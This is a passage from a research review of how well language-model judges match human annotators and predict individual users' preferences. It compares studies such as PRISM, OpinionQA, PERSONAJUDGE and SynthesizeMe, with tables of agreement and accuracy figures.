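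The same study reports that the judge did at least as well as a participant 84.1% of the time on the Alternative Annotator Test. The test removes one participant and checks whether the judge's answer has at least as much support among the others as that participant's answer, so the judge succeeds automatically whenever the two answers match. In the simplest version of my calculation, with the same majority shares, a coin flip would succeed about 67% of the time and another participant about 78%. The judge beat both, but by less than the 84.1% figure alone might suggest.

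He, Shan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *PERSONAJUDGE*, designed a fairer comparison in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They compare a judge's scores with the median scores of a human panel, and each panel member's scores with the median of the other members. This way, both the judge and the people are compared with a median, which is less noisy than one person's scores. The researchers applied this method to existing human scores for summaries of computer code, the readability of code, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes on their changes to code. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, for two of the three tasks.

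| | Human raters with one another | One person and the rest of the panel | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 (Mistral Large) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

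When people and models are scored against the same kind of target, GPT-4 is no better than people at judging whether a commit message explains why the code changed, and Mistral Large is no better at judging readability. Both look better than people when the human baseline is how well raters agree with one another. The three newer models scored significantly below the fairer, same-target baseline in all nine overall comparisons, six of which were for code summaries.

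The newer models did not consistently improve on the older judges either. Each beat the best original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. This counts against the prediction that newer judges should agree more closely with the majority, although the test may understate their agreement. The researchers reused the original prompts word for word, which had worked best with the older models. Alpha is also lower for a judge that is consistently stricter or more lenient than people, even if it ranks the answers the same way.

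Language models are sometimes stricter or more generous than human annotators. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), every disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the annotators' majority was one step on the scoring scale. The model was too strict on completeness and too generous on structural clarity. Such errors lower agreement on scores but could leave pairwise verdicts unchanged.

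He, Shan and colleagues also explain why model judges often seem to outperform people on contested items. Selecting items by disagreement can produce such a lead by itself. On the code summaries whose content people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the panel's median, while people's agreement with one another was close to zero. The researchers then put a human rater in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That rater had a similar lead over the other two, and a larger one than GPT-4-turbo had on the same summaries.

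Judges agree with people much more often when the question is narrow, and people also agree more with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule, which depends less on taste. The judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time, and annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

### When people disagree with one another

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so the invented example with 40 contested items out of 100 was realistic.

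The researchers then ran an LLM judge with the prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| How the annotators voted | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Preferences diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
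| Most annotators declared a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when annotators were split as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often overall when annotators were split, but not when they had strong preferences on both sides.

If 55% of people prefer the detailed recipe, a judge asked which recipe most people prefer is right to pick it. But the judge would give the same verdict if 95% preferred it, and a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell these cases apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. A tie, though, could mean either that people are divided or that nobody cares. An estimate of the share of people who prefer each answer would distinguish all of these cases.

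The researchers read samples of the pairs and noted likely causes of the annotators' disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. This suggests much of the disagreement comes from taste rather than carelessness. But the researchers inferred these causes from reading the pairs, and without repeat labelling nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is stable.

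When people disagree about which answer is better, a judge that clearly favors one side puts some chatbots at a disadvantage. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot should comply with a borderline request. On MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged over this choice, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also looked for divisive requests in WildBench, another chatbot benchmark. Among the 50 requests their method ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer in all 21.

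For ambiguous requests, the judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several possible meanings (8.48 out of 10 on average) than to answers that asked the user what they meant (6.94). It would probably mark a chatbot down for asking Maria whether she wants something quick, even if she would be glad of the question.

### Why judges may match the consensus

Many chatbots used as judges were trained on human preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices between answers, then use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is why models such as GPT-4 match people's judgments well. If so, a judge can reproduce the taste of a large crowd without any information about the person asking.

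The same researchers trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to judge answers using 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. It then matched 85.5% of other visitors' votes when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 56.8% when ties were included. The untrained model had often failed to give its verdict in the required format, so part of the improvement comes from learning that format. The test votes also came from the same website and concerned many of the same models, so Vicuna may have learned to recognise the style of the stronger ones.

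Preference training could also explain why judges are so decisive. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward, a reward model trained on human preferences. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. When most annotators had declared a tie, the figure was still 76%. The researchers' own reward models scored pairs on which annotators disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn which answer more people prefer, but not how large the majority is. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies compares the same model as a judge before and after preference training.

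Similar training might also make judges resemble one another more than they resemble people. On Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with Claude 95% of the time, with GPT-3.5 94% of the time and with visitors 87% of the time. This gap alone doesn't show a shared bias, because two judges that always predicted the majority vote would agree with each other on every item and still disagree with every voter in the minority. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) provides a stricter test by comparing judges with the average of several people's ratings, which contains less individual noise. The judges still agreed with one another more than with people, by about 0.09 to 0.15 on a correlation scale.

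Agreement between judges is useful but limited evidence about what people prefer. When Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict in the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, annotators with a clear preference agreed with it 83.2% of the time, up from 76.3% overall. In the remaining cases, about one in six, both judges chose the conversation that the annotator rejected.

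## Predicting one person's choice from a profile

A demographic profile makes a language-model judge only slightly better at predicting what a particular person would choose. In the best-known test, from 2024, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot replies a person had rated higher. It was right 72.8% of the time with the person's profile and 68.5% without it. Tests with newer models have found no larger benefit.

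### The test of GPT-4

Dong and colleagues showed the judge a profile, a question and two answers, and asked which answer the user would most likely prefer. For PRISM, the profile listed the participant's age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment status, education, marital status and religion. Participants had also written two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave, as Kirk and colleagues explain, but the profile left these out. The judge gave its verdict without writing an explanation first, and then rated its certainty from 1 to 100. Under the instructions, a score of 20 or less meant that the profile offered little or no evidence for the choice, and a score above 80 meant that it offered "direct and explicit evidence".

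The researchers tested four models on four datasets. The judge always chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Command R+ | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two responses a person wrote | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply a participant rated higher | 72.8% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
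| OpinionQA | Which of two survey answers a person gave | 63.5% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two essays a person wrote | 59.1% | 50.7% | 54.1% | 52.9% |
| Average | | 72.5% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 63.8% |

The correct answers all come from the people in the profiles, but only PRISM records a preference between chatbot replies. OpinionQA contains opinions from a Pew Research survey panel. Dong and colleagues used 15 of its two-option questions and about 200 people's answers to each. In the other two datasets, the judge had to work out who wrote a text. GPT-4's average of 72.5% therefore combines three different tasks, and it drops to 65.1% without Personal Reddit.

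The Reddit task is close to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The dataset's creators built it to test whether a model can infer facts about people from their posts. For example, someone who remembers coming home from school to watch *Twin Peaks*, which aired in 1990 and 1991, is probably in their late forties now. Dong and colleagues point out that if a profile mentions outdoor activities, and one response praises hiking while the other praises watching films at home, the judge only has to pick the response that matches the profile. If Maria's profile says she is a nurse, a judge could easily identify her post about night shifts, but it couldn't tell from that which chickpea recipe she would like.

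Empathetic Conversations was the hardest dataset, even though its profiles included personality scores. People had read news articles, mostly very negative ones, and written essays in response. Dong and colleagues suspect that most people react to such articles similarly, so the essays would do little to identify their writers.

The profile raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.8% on PRISM, from 57.5% to 63.5% on OpinionQA and from 49.8% to 59.1% on Empathetic Conversations. The caption attributes these numbers to Command R+, but the numbers with a profile exactly match GPT-4's. The gain was smallest on PRISM, the task closest to what an LLM judge normally does. GPT-4 did better on PRISM than on OpinionQA mainly because one chatbot reply is often better than the other for almost everyone, while neither answer to an opinion question is.

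Dong and colleagues do not report how a majority predictor would have done on OpinionQA. It would have scored at least about 57.5%, GPT-4's accuracy without a profile, because a judge with no information about the respondents can't beat a majority predictor. If about 64% of respondents gave the majority answer to a typical question, the majority predictor would have matched GPT-4's accuracy with profiles.

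The results with ties are also hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues write that models rarely declared a tie when allowed to, and GPT-4's accuracy on Empathetic Conversations fell to 41.7%. But its accuracy on PRISM stayed at 72.7%, although about a fifth of the pairs were ties. A judge that never declared a tie would have scored about 58%, so GPT-4 must have recognised many of them.

### Why a profile helps so little

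Dong and colleagues blame most of the errors on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often contains nothing relevant to the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor barely helps to predict their favourite drinks. Two of the three researchers, Hu and Collier, had already measured how much profiles can explain in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024). They analysed ten sets of ratings in which several people had judged the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used regression to estimate $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the raters' profiles could account for.

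Profiles explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The texts usually explained far more, up to about 70%, and a quarter or more of the variation remained unexplained in nearly every dataset. Profiles explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, but those profiles included political attitudes and behaviour, and voting in the United States follows group lines closely. None of these datasets records preferences between chatbot answers, but choosing between two recipes from a chatbot seems more like rating a tweet than voting for a president.

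A small $R^2$ can mean no improvement in accuracy at all. In the earlier recipe example, age divided people into two equal groups in which 70% and 50% preferred the detailed recipe, but knowing someone's age didn't improve the prediction. The variance of a yes-or-no choice with a 60% share is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and each group lies 0.1 from the average, so

$$R^2 = \frac{0.1^2}{0.24} \approx 4\%.$$

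In the same example, the past choices, with shares of 90% and 30%, have an $R^2$ of 37.5% and raise accuracy from 60% to 80%.

Profiles help more when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose half of all people prefer each answer, and a profile divides them into two equal groups that lean in opposite directions. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{R^2}}{2},$$

which is 59% for an $R^2$ of 3% and 66% for an $R^2$ of 10%. Even on these favourable items, a profile as informative as the best of the ten datasets would leave a judge wrong about a third of the time.

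Hu and Collier also tested whether language models could use the information that profiles did contain. Six models predicted individual ratings in four of the datasets, with and without the rater's profile. Adding the profile improved predictions only slightly across the six models. GPT-4 improved clearly only on irony, where its kappa with individual raters rose from 0.12 to 0.20. Its kappa fell from 0.24 to 0.20 on one set of toxicity ratings, even though profiles explained ratings better there than in the other three datasets.

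In a further experiment with four open models, profiles helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, for example when five people gave a text 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The models could then move a prediction up or down by one point. Profiles helped less when ratings ranged from one end of the scale to the other. Such small adjustments aren't possible in a pairwise comparison, where a profile either reverses the verdict or leaves it unchanged.

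The models did better when profiles were more informative. Hu and Collier had language models predict 600 people's answers to 21 questions from an American election survey, using two levels of profile detail. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70B, captured about 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. When the regression could explain less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained almost none. This supports Dong and colleagues' explanation, since the same kind of model that failed with uninformative profiles could predict well from informative ones.

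### Stated certainty

Even when many profiles contain nothing relevant, a judge could still be useful if it recognised when it was only guessing. Dong and colleagues therefore kept only the verdicts for which the model stated a certainty of at least 80. The model writes this number in its reply, and the researchers did not calculate it from the model's internal workings. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

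| Dataset | Items with high stated certainty | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 4 of 506 | 100% | 58.8% |
| Personal Reddit | 243 of 523 | 94.2% | 95.0% |

On PRISM and OpinionQA, GPT-4 was about 20 points more accurate when it stated high certainty. But a developer who used only its high-certainty verdicts would discard 88% of the PRISM items and 84% of the OpinionQA items. The remaining items would also be atypical, so a comparison of two personalised chatbots might rest mostly on requests for which personalisation was easy or made no difference.

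The same threshold gave very different results with other models. Llama 3 stated high certainty on 758 of 998 PRISM items and was right on 75.3% of them. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 stated high certainty on nearly all the items, with an accuracy of 56.8%, while Command R+ did so on only two. A developer would need some first-person labels to choose a threshold for each judge, and would have to recheck it after changing the model.

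A model may state high certainty because the profile contains strong evidence about the person's taste, as the instructions require, or because one answer is much better than the other. To find out which, Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 with profiles that contained only the person's religion, as they report in their June 2024 preprint. GPT-4 still stated high certainty on 92 PRISM items and was right on 81 of them, or 88.0%. Its overall accuracy was 72.7%, almost the same as with the full profile.

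Religion alone probably didn't give GPT-4 "direct and explicit evidence" about so many choices between chatbot replies. GPT-4 was probably recognising pairs in which one reply was obviously better. Dong and colleagues offer the same explanation, writing that in many PRISM pairs the better choice "remains evident regardless of the persona". On OpinionQA, neither option is better written, so the answers gave no such clue, and GPT-4's certainty did fall when the profile contained less information. Given only the person's religion, it stated high certainty on just 10 items and was right on 4 of them.

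The published version of November 2024 makes this less clear. Dong and colleagues replaced the religion test with separate tests of location, ethnicity and education. With only one of these features, GPT-4 stated high certainty on no PRISM items, and its accuracy was between 58.7% and 61.2%, compared with 68.5% with no profile. With all three together, it stated high certainty on 115 items and was right on 90.4% of them. If high certainty reflected only obvious winners, it should not have disappeared with one feature and returned with three. It is also unclear why including someone's education would make predictions less accurate than giving no profile at all.

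The religion result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. A better test would collect GPT-4's certainty scores with no profile, and again with a different person's profile. If the same pairs received high scores each time, the scores would reflect the quality of the answers rather than knowledge of the user.

### Tests with newer models

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* filtered PRISM to remove pairs with an obvious winner, keeping only those on which several judges disagreed. It also kept only requests that a language model had rated as suitable for personalisation. It then reused Dong and colleagues' prompt with three Llama models.

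| Model | Without a profile | With a demographic profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Only the smallest model clearly benefited from the profile, and the largest did no better with it than without. The scores are low partly because the pairs were selected for disagreement among the judges, so at least one judge is wrong on every pair. Comparing the two columns is fairer, because both cover the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from 2025, scored 56.5% on these pairs without a profile, only about two points above Llama 3.3 70B.

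The same researchers trained reward models on PRISM ratings without identifying who gave each rating. The version based on Llama 3.3 70B predicted 63.5% of the choices, about nine points more than the untrained judge. Even on these contested pairs, the participants shared tastes that the untrained judge had missed, and learning them improved predictions far more than having a participant's age, religion and education. A judge can therefore improve after training on a group's choices without learning to tell the group's members apart.

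In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B summarise up to 100 of a person's posts on the social network Bluesky into a short biography. From this biography, the model could tell whether a new post came from the same person 82.8% of the time. To create training data for predicting PRISM preferences, the researchers reduced the biographies to categories such as age and gender. In 87.2% of pairs, the model then chose the same reply whether the profile came from a real person's posts or was invented. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of detail. As in the Reddit task, though, a profile that can identify a writer may still be of little use for predicting their preferences.

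Most other recent tests ask models to predict survey answers, as Dong and colleagues did with OpinionQA. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models the demographics of real respondents to two surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They then compared the models' predictions with those of simple statistical methods, which Dong and colleagues had not done. One of these methods was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

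None of the four models beat the best of these methods. On the American survey, they at most matched the lookup table and did worse than a statistical model trained on real answers. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap, and neither did using larger models. One reason may be that the models stereotyped people, treating demographics as far more predictive than they are. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because the researchers built them from other people's answers to the same questions. A developer needs such answers to build the lookup table, but may not need a language model for this task after collecting some.

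In some surveys, a demographic profile barely helps predict a person's answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a regression trained on demographics was right 47.0%. A model trained on people's answers to other questions reached 58.3%, so the answers were more predictable than the demographic result suggests.

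*General Decision Models* (2026) tested several systems on 277,500 answers from SocioBench, a collection of social surveys. The best system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned on, correctly predicted 40.4% of the answers from demographic profiles. Chen and colleagues point out that SocioBench does not include a simple statistical predictor for comparison, so the 40.4% could be better or worse than always giving the most common answer.

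Noise in people's answers does not fully explain these weak results. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later for a new experiment, and had GPT-4o simulate each one from their earlier profile. GPT-4o roughly reproduced the participants' overall ranking of four chatbots, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than the consistency of people's own answers would allow.

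These results fit the hypothesis that predictions from a short profile improve little as judges get stronger, because what the judges lack is information about the person. They do not settle it, because the surveys measure opinions rather than preferences between chatbot replies, and demographic profiles were tested on the contested PRISM pairs only with Llama models. Repeating the original PRISM test with a leading model from late 2026, with and without profiles, would provide more direct evidence.

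### How well people predict someone else's choice

People who see only a profile do about as well as GPT-4 at this task. Dong and colleagues asked American crowd workers to predict respondents' answers from their profiles on 300 of the OpinionQA items, with three workers for each item. The majority answer was right on 190 items (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right on 187 (62.3%). Individual workers were right 59.6% of the time. Two workers who had read the same profile agreed only about 60% of the time, so people often had to guess.

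The study's abstract says that GPT-4 "surpasses human performance on high-certainty samples". The evidence is that GPT-4 answered 38 of 48 items correctly (79.2%), while the workers' majority answer was correct on 30 of 42 (71.4%). With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 percentage points in the workers' favour to 26 in GPT-4's. The items also differed, because GPT-4 and the workers were each scored on the items where their own certainty was high.

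Individual workers were only slightly more accurate when they felt sure (94 of 146 correct, or 64.4%) than when they did not (58.7%). GPT-4 may therefore be better than a single person at recognising when a profile is informative, but showing this would take a larger test on the same items. The more useful result for developers is that the workers' predictions were as unreliable as GPT-4's, so hiring people to read profiles would not have solved the problem.

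People also misjudge others when they have much more information than a profile. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, used 1,400 reviews in which people described an expensive purchase and rated their emotions, their view of what had happened and what they planned to do next. Two crowd workers read each review and estimated the writer's ratings. The readers' estimates of what the writers would do next correlated at 0.47 with the writers' own ratings. Readers were less accurate overall about the writers' views of what had happened. Among those ratings, they did fairly well on how pleasant or fair the experience had been, and worst on how far the writer held circumstances responsible. Yeo and Jaidka conclude that readers' and writers' ratings matched moderately at most.

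Because of these errors, models that predicted whether writers would recommend a product or buy it again were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate when they used readers' ratings instead of the writers' own. The readers had a first-hand account of the experience they were judging, while annotators in personalisation studies often have only a short description of a person. Third-person labels are therefore a weak substitute for asking the user, even when the annotators are careful.

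### High agreement when nobody asks the user

A judge can nevertheless agree closely with outside annotators about personalisation. Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to score personalised answers to requests from URS Bench, a collection of questions from chatbot users. To check the judge, they showed nine computer science graduate students pairs of answers, each with a user profile, and asked which answer was "more personalized and useful". The students made 419 judgements, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80.

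The judge's 90.14% agreement with the students on URS Bench is far above the 62.3% that GPT-4 scored on the crowd workers' OpinionQA items, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-4 had to predict an answer that a real person had given. URS Bench paired profiles of Bluesky users with requests from other people, so the person in the profile had never asked the question or seen either answer, and there was no first-person label to check the judge against. The 90.14% shows that the judge and the students read the profiles similarly and had similar ideas of what a personalised answer looks like.

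Some of the comparisons were probably also easy. The answers came from two small models before and after training on personalised examples. This training raised the judge's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10 for one model and from 6.64 to 7.46 for the other. If many pairs compared an answer from before training with one from after, the students and the judge could often agree without making fine distinctions. The judge had also produced the training examples, which could have led it to score the trained models' answers higher, although the students' agreement suggests that they liked those answers too.

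An answer can also use a profile in ways the person it describes would not want. Li and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes forced personal details into answers that did not need them. One model framed a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*. In one training example, an intensive care doctor who loves football asks for ten names for an orange cat. The suggestions include Cortisol, after the stress hormone, and Maradona. A judge and nine students could easily agree that this list is more personal than one with Ginger and Marmalade, but only the doctor could say whether they would want to use those names.

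## Predicting one person's choice from their past judgements and interviews

Examples of a person's past choices, or a long interview with them, usually help a language model predict their answers more than a demographic profile does. The gains range from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. In some studies, though, a model with hundreds of facts about a person did no better than a simple guess, such as the answer most people give.

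### Examples of a rater's own verdicts

For PERSONAJUDGE, He and colleagues recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies. In one task they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the less harmful one, with "neutral" also allowed in both. Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Every annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements.

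The interface logged each annotator's clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. Annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the replies and reached a verdict. A verdict took just under a minute on average, and the spoken explanation took another five minutes or so.

The researchers drew examples from 40 of each annotator's judgements and tested the judge on the other 60. The prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, each with the conversation, both replies and the annotator's verdict. Some versions added the spoken reasoning for those examples, the interface logs, or both. With four models, this made 64 settings. He et al. recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasoning.

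| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasoning | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Four models, no examples (average) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| All 64 settings with examples (average) | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Always guessing the annotator's most frequent verdict | about 50% | about 47% |

The recommended setting gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Both gains would be statistically significant if the researchers had planned to test only that setting, but they chose it after seeing the results for all 64 settings. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference from the same model without examples remained significant in only three harmlessness settings and no helpfulness settings. The true gain is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

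A control with examples from other annotators gives better evidence that the judge learned something specific to the person. With the same model, number of examples and format, an annotator's own examples produced higher accuracy than other annotators' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness (47.7% against 45.0%) and 4.4 points on helpfulness (51.5% against 47.1%). On harmlessness, the advantage grew from zero with one example to about four points with eight, while on helpfulness it was already about four points with one. This fits the prediction that the benefit of a personal record should disappear when the judge is given someone else's.

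Spoken reasoning helped more than any other addition, while the logs tended to lower accuracy.

| What each example contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdict and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdict, reasoning and logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |

These are averages over all models and numbers of examples. Adding a person's reasoning to their verdicts gives a significant gain only on helpfulness. An explanation probably helps because a verdict has many possible causes. If Tom picks the short recipe, he may dislike long answers or not own a food processor. The judge can learn which from his explanation, although people who explain a choice afterwards may give reasons that didn't drive it. The logs were long lists of events with screen coordinates and times. A simple summary, such as how long Tom spent on each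 reply, might have been more useful.

### What the judge learned about the raters

Averaged over all settings, the judge did not significantly beat a program that always guesses the annotator's most frequent verdict. It scored about two points lower on harmlessness and four points higher on helpfulness. The recommended setting scored eight or nine points above this baseline on both tasks, but it was picked from 64 settings, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

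The comparison also slightly disadvantages the judge. When it predicted whether an annotator had any preference, its prompt contained equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples wherever possible. The examples therefore didn't show how often the annotator answered "neutral", which is the information the baseline uses. Adding each person's usual mix of verdicts to the prompt would be an easy improvement to try.

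Neutral verdicts also explain much of the average gain on harmlessness. The four models answered "neutral" in 1% to 2% of cases without examples and in 10% to 20% with them, while people did so in 44%. This change raised accuracy for annotators who often answered "neutral" and tended to lower it for the rest. Averaged over all settings, accuracy rose for ten of the 21 annotators and fell for eleven. For one annotator it rose from 12% to 53%, presumably because that person answered "neutral" most of the time. Without the three annotators who gained most, average accuracy would have fallen by more than one percentage point.

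He and colleagues also looked at items on which an annotator disagreed with the consensus of the three people who had judged the item. The judge correctly predicted the annotator's verdict 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. They describe this accuracy as "unattainable from group-level information", which is too strong, because random guessing among three verdicts would score 33%.

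More encouragingly, the judge departed from the consensus 12 to 15 points more often when the annotator had also done so. When both departed, it picked the annotator's verdict 62% to 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the judge may depart from the consensus more often on items that divide people, whichever annotator it is predicting. Running it on the same items without examples would have shown how much of this agreement is specific to the annotator.

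All of this concerns raters rather than users. The annotators compared replies in conversations that other people had held, so they had no use for either answer. A rater may well choose "neutral" where the person who asked would have a clear preference. A judge that can predict how Tom rates strangers' conversations may still fail to predict which recipe he wants for his own dinner.

### Past choices of chatbot users

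*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tested judges on people who had asked the questions themselves. The test covered 131 Chatbot Arena visitors, with a median of seven recorded choices each, and about 720 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. Like the demographic test on PRISM, it used pairs on which several judges had disagreed.

SynthesizeMe first has a model guess which answer the user chose and why, with no information about the user. It discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses, and the model uses the rest to write a description of the user's tastes. For Maria, the description might be that she likes practical answers without background information. The method then searches for the past choices that are most useful as examples, testing them on other choices by the same person. The judge receives the description, the examples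 or both.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a written description | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no personal information | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with SynthesizeMe | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| Trained reward model, no personal information | 71.5% | 63.5% |
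| Trained reward model with written descriptions | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B predicted a person's choices better when given their past choices, but not when given only a description of them. On PRISM, it also did better with past choices than with a demographic profile, with which it had scored 53.9%. The descriptions may not have been specific enough. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether each description matched what the participant had written about their wishes for an AI system. It found a strong match for 56% of the descriptions written by Llama 3.3 70B, but also for 46% to 47% of descriptions paired with a random participant.

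A similar problem may affect judges for film recommendations. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) have a model turn a person's film ratings into a short profile, which a judge uses to decide whether the person would like films they have not rated. Their sample profile describes someone with "a diverse range of movie preferences" who likes complex storylines and iconic characters, a description that would fit many film lovers. Their design also includes a judge that sees the ratings themselves, which preserve exceptions that a summary leaves out.

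On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice from a person, up to fifteen, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by about 0.8 points, and five choices were enough to beat the judge without personal information. Nobody knows how far accuracy would keep rising with more choices, because the datasets contain few people with longer records.

The gain was smaller with the strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. SynthesizeMe raised its score by 1.3 points on PRISM and lowered it by 1.8 points on Chatbot Arena. Both figures come from single runs, and the Chatbot Arena test set is small. The researchers suggest that Google may have trained the Gemini models on the public Chatbot Arena votes. If so, the judge's high score there without personal information may partly result from that training.

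The trained reward model, which treats all users alike, beat Llama 3.3 70B given a user's past choices by almost ten points on Chatbot Arena and six on PRISM. Adding descriptions of individual users made no clear difference. Three earlier kinds of personalised reward model, which convert a user's choices into a numerical summary or match the user to typical groups, scored between 54% and 61%. The general model was trained on much more data, including choices from users who had made too few for personalisation, so its lead doesn't prove that personal information is useless. Still, a personalised judge should have to beat both a general model trained on the same population and the same judge without the user's history.

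### Statements about a person's values

Language models still struggled to predict answers better than always choosing the most common one, even with far more information about each person. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned World Values Survey answers on religion, politics, trust and similar subjects into sentences such as "I feel very secure these days." For each of 800 people, they gave models up to 200 of the person's own statements and asked which of several other statements that person would endorse. Random guessing scored 45.4% in the simpler version of the test, which groups answers by their general direction.

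| Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on other people's answers, 200 statements | 74.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy improved by almost nine points with 200 statements, but it needed about 50 of them to do as well as it did with a list of demographic facts. Even with all 200, it was slightly less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best untrained model in the test, reached 64.7%, which is also no better than that baseline.

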